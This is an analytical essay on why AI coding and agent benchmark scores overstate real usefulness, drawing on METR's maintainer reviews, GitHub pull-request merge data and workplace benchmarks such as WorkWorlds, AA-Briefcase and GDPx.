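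The human-written version counts the clusters with an existing library function, then walks through the text, copies the clusters in range and stops. Claude's version uses a helper function Claude wrote to record the position of every break between clusters, then cuts the text at the right two places. It also checks the type of each input, which the reviewers considered redundant. The code passed all 26 tests, and METR judged the two versions functionally identical. But the pull request lacked adequate tests and documentation, had formatting errors, and was wordier than necessary. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

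Whether code passed the tests only loosely indicated how much work was left. In one hypothesis task, Claude's three-line fix failed two tests because it ignored rules that users can register for their own data types. The reviewers estimated that repairing it would take 20 minutes. They estimated 30 minutes for another stdlib function, although they found no fault in its core.

### The time a repair takes

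METR estimated that the 15 PRs needed an average of 42 minutes of repair each, while the original maintainers had averaged 78 minutes on a whole task. Starting from the agent's PR therefore saves a developer time only if everything else takes less than 36 minutes, including writing the instructions, waiting for the agent, and reading the result closely enough to find its faults.

The formula for the change in completion time given earlier, c/T − p, assumed that developers throw a bad attempt away. If they repair it instead, and the repair takes r, the change is

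(c + r)/T − 1

Here c includes the time spent instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its work. If r is 42 minutes and T is 78, a developer finishes 21% faster when c is 20 minutes and 18% slower when c is 50. So an agent that does nearly half of the job can still slow people down.

The four PRs that passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. That leaves 52 minutes for everything else when a PR passes and 30 when it fails. In practice, developers don't know whether a PR would pass, because the human-written tests used for grading did not exist until someone had solved the problem.

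METR calls its repair times "very rough". Reviewers who were not the projects' own maintainers compared each PR with the human one and guessed how long the changes would take. The result is sensitive to these guesses. If repairs took 57 minutes on average, a developer would have only 21 minutes left, but if they took 27, the developer would have 51. The calculation also treats waiting as lost time, although a developer can do other work while an agent runs. It shows that a slowdown was plausible with the tools of early 2025, but it can't establish how large one was.

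The two projects are also unusually strict. Each has hundreds of contributors and would soon become unmanageable without firm rules on documentation and testing. Most of the table would not matter to someone who needs a script for one afternoon. The scaffold was also basic, and METR thought that project-specific instructions with good examples might close some of the gap.

The agent's errors and inadequate tests look more like a weakness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet than a result of missing context. The projects hold their discussions in public, and the reviewers read every issue and concluded that none required private knowledge. The agent's instructions told it to run the formatting checks, yet three of the four PRs that passed the tests had formatting, linting or typing errors. In the hypothesis task, a maintainer had written in the issue which file the new tests belonged in, but the agent's tests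 were still inadequate.

### Four maintainers review SWE-bench patches

In August 2025, METR's own staff reviewed the code. For a larger study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Those three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed patches from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

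The maintainers saw each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project, and nobody told them whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had no continuous integration, the automatic checks a project runs on every pull request, so they had to rely on being told that the patch had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents for proper ones. This favored the models, since inadequate testing came up often in the earlier study.

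METR reports that maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. The per-model counts in its appendix show that 265 of these had passed the automated grader, and the main results rest on those. The other 31 had failed, and maintainers reviewed them as a separate check. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports 296 reviewed patches without separating the two groups, which could lead readers to think that all of them had passed. An unexplained discrepancy remains in METR's test of whether reviewers became harsher when they saw the same issue again (they didn't). That test uses 329 patches that had passed, 17 more than the 265 AI patches and 47 human ones combined.

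Maintainers differ in taste and may reject a good patch. To find out how often, METR included the 47 human "golden" patches, all of which the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. On average, they rated these golden patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

The study then divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its normalized score is 34/68, or 50%. A score of 100% would mean that the maintainers accept the model's patches as often as the human-written patches that the projects had merged.

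The division assumes that maintainers never accept an unusable patch. If they accept 68% of usable patches and 10% of unusable ones, and q is the share of patches that are usable, then the acceptance rate is 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q). An acceptance rate of 34% then implies a q of 41% instead of 50%, so the normalized scores may be too high. They could also be too low if maintainers recognized some golden patches, which are part of their own projects, and accepted them too readily, because the 68% would then be too high.

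### The size of the gap

On average, the automated pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the normalized merge rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the merge rate without normalization. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all the patches, or 33% after normalization. Maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. After normalization, they would not merge a little over 40% of passing AI patches, slightly below the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

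The standard error leaves out the uncertainty about the golden baseline, which is considerable with only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for golden patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The result was similar when METR used a laxer standard and counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of golden patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their automated scores.

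Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. According to The Decoder, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to such basic errors. Similarly, *SWE-ABS* used stricter tests and rejected about one in five patches that the original tests had passed. Part of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions therefore comes from tests that let wrong code through, and the rest comes from quality problems that no test would check.

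The problems with the patches changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became working code of poor quality, which hardly changed how much of its work maintainers would merge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

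METR also converted both kinds of grade into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by automated grading | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

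Claude Sonnet 4.5's two horizons, 8 minutes and 50 minutes, differ about sixfold as rounded, and METR gives the ratio as roughly seven. This gap and the drop of about half in the pass rate describe the same data. In SWE-bench, a model's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest drop in the whole curve moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. Most of the tasks are also short, so several of these horizons are extrapolations. Fithian's finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI is another reason not to make much of the difference.

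### Weak evidence that the gap is widening

The skeptics' third claim is that usefulness rises more slowly than scores. The five models provide limited evidence for testing it because they were released over little more than a year. Over that time, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated pass rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

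The estimate of how fast the gap is widening is also fragile. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap itself stayed at 20.6 points. It widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but narrowed by 12 points a year in scikit-learn.

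Even if the gap is really widening, that doesn't mean patches that pass the tests are getting worse. The normalized and unnormalized trends together imply that the automated pass rate rose by about 28 percentage points a year and the normalized merge rate by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing patches, about 58% after normalization, the gap would still have widened by about 12 points a year (42% of 28). It widened by a measured 9.6 points a year, so mergeable work grew about as fast, in proportion, as work that passed the tests.

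Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same study, that the models had not become better programmers for more than a year. It looks only at the merge rates, not the automated scores, and finds that a flat line predicted them slightly better than a rising one. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for the flat line and 11 for the rising one. With only five models, that difference is too small to rule out either steady improvement or a plateau.

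### Good patches that the tests rejected

In its main results, METR counts every patch that failed the automated tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, METR asked maintainers to review the 31 failing patches, and they would have merged a patch for only one of the 27 issues covered (3.7%). This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks from the same benchmark, which found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them.

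OpenAI counted tasks on which a good solution might fail, whereas the maintainers judged actual patches. A patch can fail an unfair test and also have defects of its own. The maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, so they would presumably have rejected many that had failed unfairly.

A rough calculation shows that some disagreement remains. OpenAI found overly narrow tests in 35.5% of its tasks and overly wide ones in another 18.8%. If the same shares of the failing patches had failed for those reasons alone, and the maintainers had accepted 40% of those patches, they would have accepted patches for four to six of the 27 issues, but they accepted one.

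Selection probably explains part of the difference, since OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. The oldest models in METR's study failed many sound tasks because their code was wrong. The 31 patches were not a random sample either, since they came from a pilot and a later check. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

The 3.7% is therefore probably too low. But even at 19%, the average gap between automated grading and maintainers' decisions would fall only from about 24 points to 12, so unfair tests cannot account for all of it.

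### One attempt, without feedback

The larger objection is that each model had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while a human contributor normally submits a draft, receives requests for changes and revises it. The golden patches had already been through this process. A real project would also run its automatic checks on the agent's PR and return the errors, which the agent could then fix. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and the latest model it tests is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

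Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued on X that such gaps don't last long. According to The Decoder, he thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold gap closes fast. At that pace, a sevenfold difference in time horizon would mean that maintainers accept models' work on tasks of a given length about 8 to 17 months after models can pass the tests on them. This assumes that the time horizon grows as fast by maintainers' standards as it does by tests, which the data can't confirm. The confidence interval for the difference between the two doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

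*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models on whether maintainers would merge their code, using 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, at over 40 hours each, and listed what they would require of a pull request. A solution scores zero if it misses any "blocker", a requirement that a maintainer would insist on before merging. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the requirements it meets. Programs check the requirements that can be tested automatically, such as whether the agent's new tests fail on the original, broken code, and a language model judges style and readability.

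Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% across all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Unlike the agents in the March study, it received each project's written guidelines for testing, linting and style, so missing instructions explain less of its shortfall than of theirs.

One task shows how demanding the standard is. A C++ project needed a function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the word "warning" to a message and sends it to the error output, and the agent had to use it for every warning in the code. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made consistent use of the function a condition of acceptance,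 so the solution failed.

In ordinary work, a reviewer would point this out in one comment and the agent would probably fix it within minutes. FrontierCode, like the March study, measures whether the first attempt is acceptable. That is useful to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but it understates how useful the model is to someone who reviews everything anyway.

Scores rose quickly on this stricter standard as well. LLM Reference, which compiles published results, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks as of October 2026, about 20 points above the June figure for Opus 4.8. The comparison isn't exact, because the later score comes from a revised version that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online. Epoch AI also reports that Cognition has since moved to version 2.0. Cognition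 runs the tests itself. Even so, a 20-point rise in four months is hard to reconcile with the idea that code quality had stopped improving.

### What maintainers do with agents' pull requests

Since 2025, agents have submitted many code changes to real projects, so their performance can be checked without a benchmark. *AIDev* (2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, and most studies of the subject use this collection.

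*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (PRs) by AI coding agents and found that projects had merged 82.6% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 65.2% of Cursor's, 59.0% of Claude Code's, 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of GitHub Copilot's. Documentation PRs had the highest merge rate, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. The overall rate was 71%, but it falls to 51% without Codex, which submitted about two thirds of the PRs.

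These rates depend heavily on which PRs a researcher counts. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same collection but keeps only closed PRs that come from projects with permissive licenses and have a comment from someone other than the creator. With this selection, Copilot's rate rises from 43.0% to 68.0% and Devin's from 53.8% to 61.6%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) takes closed PRs from more popular projects, those with at least 500 stars (a star is a user's bookmark), and counts 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected, a rate of 61%.

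A merge is also weaker evidence of quality than the verdicts of METR's maintainers, because often nobody reviews the code closely. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' performance improvements and 65% of people's. The median wait for a merge was 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, for agents and 2.65 hours for people. Two minutes is hardly enough time to read a change, let alone check that it makes a program faster. The study found no significant difference in maintainability between the two groups. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

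Comparing agents with people is difficult because they submit different kinds of work. The cleanest comparison may be one by Watanabe and colleagues, which covers PRs from the same developers in the same projects. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), they found that projects were less likely to merge PRs developers created with Claude Code than PRs those developers wrote themselves. This points in the same direction as METR's studies, though developers may have used the agent for less important tasks.

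The reasons for rejection only partly match the ones METR's maintainers gave. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes and found failing tests and incomplete solutions, but also workflow and timing problems. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the PR, duplicate PRs, and failing builds or tests. *Merged, Not Measured* cites another study of 717 closed agent PRs, which found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections. Rejection rates, such as the 46.41% for agents' fixes that *VeeReview* (2026) cites, therefore include many PRs that may have had nothing wrong with them.

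In March 2026, Microsoft's .NET team published data on ten months of work with Copilot's coding agent in dotnet/runtime, a codebase of about 14 million lines on which .NET programs run. Maintainers had requested 878 PRs from the agent and merged 67.9% of those they had decided on, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own staff and 79.7% for outside contributors. The team warns against using these rates to rank the agent against people, because its engineers gave the agent more limited tasks and kept the harder ones for themselves. They also started some PRs only to see what an idea would look like, then deliberately closed them.

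Because METR gave its agents only one attempt, the comparison depends on how the PRs reached that 67.9%. By the team's counts, the maintainers merged 158 PRs, about 20% of all those they decided on, with no further changes after the first human comment. They merged 255 (32%), including those 158, without any code from a human. The other 280 merged PRs include at least one change that a person made directly. Feedback and human repairs together thus more than tripled the share accepted. The 20% accepted at the first attempt is close to the 23% that METR's maintainers accepted before normalization, though the tasks and models differ too much for the match to mean much.

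These figures don't show how much of the improvement the agent could have made with feedback alone. Engineers often made a change themselves because it was quicker than explaining it, presumably on PRs they already considered worth saving. But they did this in 52% of the agent's merged PRs, while contributors other than the author did so in only 10% of people's merged PRs. The agent's merged work seems to have held up, since maintainers later reversed 3 of its 535 merged PRs (0.6%), compared with 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%).

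The team's experience also offers evidence about whether the model or its environment limited the agent's performance. At first, the agent could not download the packages it needed to build the project, so it submitted code it had never compiled, and the maintainers merged 38.1% of its PRs. After the team opened up access and wrote instructions, the rate was 69%. Microsoft attributes the improvement to better preparation rather than better models, but at most 24 PRs date from before the change, and the models also improved over the following ten months. From December 2025 to March 2026, the rate stayed between about 70% and 72%. That could mean better models no longer helped, or that engineers gave them harder tasks as they improved.

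Reviewing the agent's work also took people's time. The median merged PR drew 10 comments when the agent wrote it and 7 when a person did. The engineer who wrote the account once started nine PRs from his phone during a flight, and estimated that changes of that complexity each need at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review. METR calculated in 2025 that a developer had 36 minutes for prompting, waiting and reviewing combined.

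## Work with incomplete instructions and scattered information

An agent working on a SWE-bench task gets more help than a new colleague usually would. The issue describes the fault at length, often with steps to reproduce it, and the agent starts inside the one codebase that needs changing. At work, the request may be a single sentence, and the necessary facts may be spread across an email thread, a shared drive and last year's spreadsheet. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) compares a benchmark task to a case in a job interview, where someone who knows the subject has already picked out the relevant facts, whereas an employee works in a company that existed long before the task did.

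Benchmark builders supply this help because a grading program needs a task with a definite answer, and because it would be unfair to fail an agent over a fact it never received. But the help may also hide a weakness in the agent. Two studies from 2026 measured the help's effect by comparing the same tasks with and without it, changing as little else as possible.

### Shorter requests

For *RealSWE*, a different benchmark from Specific Labs' Real-SWE, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept the 718 requests that asked for real software work in the user's own words. A language model then sorted the contents of each request into categories. For a bug, these were the observed failure, the desired behavior, steps to reproduce the problem, details of the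 computer and software, and anything else.

Eighty-eight percent of the real requests contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with small extras such as a link or a date. A typical request would be "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro contain so little information.

The team then selected 381 benchmark tasks whose descriptions contained every category, so they could remove one category at a time. They rewrote the descriptions in the casual style of real users and cut them down to match real requests, but did not change the code or the hidden tests. Seven models attempted each version three times in the same simple scaffold.

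| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average loss was 6.4 points, or about 14% of the original score. Better models did not lose less, and the strongest of the seven lost as much as any. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second in the ranking, past a model that cost two and a half times as much per task.

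Bug fixes lost 9.1 points on average and new features only 3.7, probably because a feature request already describes what the program should do, while a bug report may describe only what goes wrong. A server that crashes on empty input could be fixed to return an empty page, show an error or ignore the request, and the hidden tests may accept only one of these. In a closer analysis of four of the models, adding the desired behavior to a bare bug report raised the success rate by 8.0 points. Reproduction steps, software details and other information together added only 1.8. Casual wording made no consistent difference.

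One more sentence from the user would therefore recover much of the loss, but by the team's count only about 5% of real requests include the desired behavior or, for a feature, the reason for wanting it. An agent could also ask for this information, but in the experiment each model received one request and then worked alone. The loss is probably smaller than 6.4 points for someone who answers the agent's questions and looks at the result.

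Other features of the design push the estimate in both directions. Kim and colleagues needed tasks with unusually full descriptions, and shortening removes the most information from those. But some models can recite fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and a model that has memorized a fix does not need the description. The study also left out the leading models of 2026, which might be better at guessing what a user wants.

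### Finding the right files

Shortening a request removes information from the task altogether. WorkWorlds leaves all the information in place, but the agent has to find it.

Hua and Lian reconstructed a pharmaceutical company, which they call PharmaCo, from records that a real company donated. They changed the records so that none matched a real product or person. The evaluator chooses an employee's position and a date, and the agent sees what that employee could have seen on that day. For someone in quality control, that is 775 files.

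Two experts with more than ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks based on real events, including an audit of a supplier's change and an assessment of a product's shelf life. For each task, each expert also selected the files the agent would need, as benchmark builders usually do. The median selection contained nine files or records.

Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did every task under both conditions, for 192 runs in total. GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the 72 criteria without knowing which condition a run came from, and experts who rechecked 240 of the verdicts agreed with 93.8% of them. The researchers also recorded whether the agent had opened the documents that each criterion depended on, and did not count seeing a file's name in a list.

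| | Expert's selection | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Agent opened the needed evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when it had opened the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Criteria met when it had not | 22% | 23% |

The last two rows are nearly the same in both columns. Agents used the evidence equally well whether it came in a folder of nine files or a drive of 775, but they found it less often in the larger collection. To check whether this accounts for the whole gap, let a be the share of criteria for which the agent opened the evidence, p the share it met when it had done so, and q the share it met when it had not. The overall pass rate is

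a·p + (1 − a)·q

If the agents given all the files had found the evidence as often as those given the experts' selections, while keeping their own values of p and q, they would have met 0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.23, or about 78%, of the criteria. That is slightly more than agents achieved with the experts' selections, so the difference in how often the agents found the evidence explains the entire gap.

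The agents were not randomly assigned which documents to find, so they may have found the evidence mainly for the easier criteria. This selection effect would make their 84.2% pass rate look better than it should. Hua and Lian therefore treat the pass rates after finding evidence as descriptive only.

On one task, which asked for a defence of a validation, the share of criteria agents met was 13 points lower with the experts' selected files, although agents opened the listed evidence just as often. The experts had probably left out related records that help a reader understand that evidence. The two experts also chose different files for five of the eight tasks. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed a task's score by 6.6 points on average, so a workplace benchmark score depends partly on who selects the files.

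It is unclear whether finding documents should count as part of a model's ability. An employee who has been at PharmaCo for a year knows where the stability reports are, but the agent starts from nothing on every run. An index of the shared drives might close some of the gap without any change to the model. But the experts' help didn't benefit the three agents equally. Grok 4.6 gained 12.8 points from it and Opus 5 gained 6.2, and Hua and Lian attribute much of Opus 5's lead on the full set of files to its skill at finding evidence. A benchmark that supplies the right files doesn't measure this skill, which newer models may be better at.

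The study used only eight tasks from one company, and the true gap in criteria met, which it measured at 8.7 points, could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. The study cost about $18,000 and took experts roughly 110 hours, which helps explain why most benchmark builders choose the files themselves.

### Tests of whole jobs

Losses of six to nine points are too small to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 30.7% on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks involving professional documents such as loan agreements and discharge summaries. Both figures come from Surge AI, which built GDP.pdf and has an interest in the test being hard. But other tests based on whole pieces of work show similar drops, and their designs help explain why.

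The most favorable results come from GDPval, a benchmark by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each requires a real work product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabeled deliverables, one by the model and one by a human professional. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models were improving roughly linearly and that the best were approaching the experts in the quality of their work.

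This result depends on two features of the design. The professional who wrote each task also chose the files that go with it, so the model never has to search for them. The model is also graded against a professional's work, so it can win even if a demanding client would have sent that work back. The human expert judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

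Kapoor and colleagues add that many published results come from GDPval-AA, which language models grade instead of people. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses human judges, as GDPval does, but samples a much narrower range of work. Wang and colleagues' survey included nine of its tasks, which covered 17% of the skills in the survey's catalogue, compared with 59% for 220 GDPval tasks.

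AA-Briefcase includes the disorganized information that GDPval leaves out. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks across four multi-week projects in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. For each task, the agent has to search hundreds of files, including company documents, meeting transcripts and exported messages. The projects contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Each deliverable is scored against a list of yes-or-no checks, and graders separately compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with that of another model's work.

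At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed the largest share of the checks, but it passed every check on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. Weaker models often missed files or handed in unusable work, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement, sometimes one buried in the source files. The stronger models as a group passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. This fits the WorkWorlds result, but here different checks are being compared, and those that need many files may be harder in other ways too.

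It is hard to tell how much has changed since June because the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, uses Elo ratings, which score models relative to one another. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, leads with 1811, and Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1653. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the stronger player wins about 71% of the time, but that figure is only approximate here because this rating also includes the checks. The newer models are clearly better than the older ones, but an Elo rating doesn't show an employer how often their work is complete.

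*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, is the broadest of these efforts. It collected 1,490 task instances in 55 fields from more than 250 professionals, mostly from completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software an expert would use, and may have to click through a design program, write code and move files within a single task. A grading program compares its output with a reference that the agent can't see. The program can give partial marks, but the headline figure counts only full passes. To limit contamination, the team published only 150 of the tasks.

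A Codex agent running GPT-5.5 scored 82% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench but less than 50% on the easiest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the agent completed 26.2% of the assignments overall and 8.6% in the hardest tier, where Claude Code running Opus 4.7 completed none. By autumn 2026, Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 38.2%.

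The rise of 12 points in a few months is encouraging but not exact. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, describes the current version as having 122 reference tasks, so the two scores may not cover the same work. The published average for the hardest tier fell from 2.6% in an earlier abstract of *Agents' Last Exam* to below 1% in the current one. This does not mean that models got worse, because the average depends on which agents and tasks are included.

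The most recent test is GDPx, which SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, with tasks in eleven fields from chip design to law. Under30CEO, a website for company founders, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed only 12% of the tasks. Agents work in a simulated workplace with a default limit of eight hours per task. In one finance task, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law.

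The eleven fields count equally, so if Opus 5.5 was among the models that scored zero in those two, it averaged about 15% in the other nine. Some low scores in biology, computer security and alignment occurred because safety filters stopped some models from doing the work, so those scores partly measure what the companies allow their models to do.

| Test | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Result for the leading model |
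|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A request and files chosen by the task's author | An expert ranks its work against a professional's | Approaching experts (2025) |
| AA-Briefcase | Hundreds of mixed files per task | Passing every check | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Input files and a computer with professional software | Full marks from a grading program | 38.2% (Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026) |
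| GDPx | A simulated workplace, with about 2,000 files in one task | Passing in a single attempt | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |

Claude Opus 5.5 appears twice in the table, with scores that differ by a factor of three. It also resolved 64.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Snorkel AI. None of these numbers is the share of office work that the model can do. The scaffold also affects scores. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra passed 16 of 101 tasks (15.8%) in OpenAI's Codex and eight (7.9%) in ChatGPT, though chance may account for part of the difference.

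### Meeting every criterion

Strict scoring accounts for much of the distance between these results and older benchmarks. Suppose a job has n independent criteria and an agent meets each with probability p. It meets all of them with probability

pⁿ

With 20 criteria, a small change in p has a large effect.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
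| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent that gets nine details in ten right therefore completes only one job in eight without a mistake. This rate matches the best score on GDPx only by coincidence, but it shows that an agent can score 12% even when most of its work is right. Strict scores also rise unevenly. As accuracy on each detail rises from 80% to 90%, the share of perfect jobs rises by 11 points, and the next five points of accuracy add another 24. Under strict scoring, steady progress can look like failure at first and like a sudden leap later.

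Counting only perfectly completed tasks also magnifies the effect of scattered information. WorkWorlds tasks have nine criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met 76.7% of them would complete about 9% of the tasks perfectly, and one that met 68.0% would complete about 3%.

In practice, criteria are not independent. An agent that misreads a request will fail many of them together, and one that gets an easy job will meet them all. Suppose each job has 20 criteria, and an agent meets all of them on half of its jobs and has an 80% chance of meeting each one on the other half. It still meets 90% of criteria on average, but it completes about 51% of its jobs perfectly, compared with 12% if it had an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion on every job. Readers therefore need both the average share of criteria met and the share of jobs completed perfectly, because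 neither can be calculated from the other.

AA-Briefcase has figures for both individual checks passed and whole tasks completed, and they show that strict scoring only partly explains the low completion rate. The stronger models passed only about half of the individual checks, far below 90%. If each task had 20 independent checks and a model had a 50% chance of passing each one, it would complete about one task in a million. The actual result of three tasks out of 91 means that successes clustered on the easier tasks, while the others needed much more than a last correction.

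Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. The GDPx figure is for a single attempt, while Snowflake, in the earlier comparison, counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a 12% chance of success per attempt would become as much as 32%. The rule suits users who can quickly recognize a good result, which most people analyzing a private equity deal can't do.

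It is also unclear how a person would score, because Artificial Analysis' launch results compare models only with other models. When METR asked maintainers to judge human-written patches that their own projects had merged, the maintainers accepted only about two thirds. A professional working from the same 2,000 files might also miss a few criteria, though surely fewer than half.

For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the time needed to check and repair its work matters most. Scattered information adds to both, because the agent misses facts and a person then has to look for them. If a report takes eight hours by hand and the agent's version needs two hours of checking and one of repairs, the agent cuts the time by about 63%. But if the agent missed a fact buried in an email, a person may have to read the emails to notice. If that raises the checking time to six hours, the saving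 falls to about 13%.

### Projects that come with their own tests

These results seem hard to reconcile with reports of agents finishing very large projects alone. Kapoor and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The project required weeks of agent time and a great deal of scaffolding, and cost about $20,000. In other projects, hundreds of agents wrote a million-line web browser, and agents rebuilt Next.js, a framework for making websites.

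Budgets explain part of the difference. Claude Fable 5's work on AA-Briefcase cost about $31 per task, and a $20,000 experiment is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks therefore understate what agents can do under favorable conditions. But a larger budget doesn't guarantee success. PYMNTS reports that one configuration in *Agents' Last Exam* used 763 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), cost $630, and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

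A more important difference may be that some projects come with a way of checking the work. An agent writing a compiler can compile an existing program and run it to see whether it behaves correctly, and it can do this thousands of times without asking anyone. An agent rebuilding Next.js can compare its version with the original. But in *Agents' Last Exam* the reference stays hidden, and an agent writing a board presentation gets no error message when it leaves out a fact from an email.

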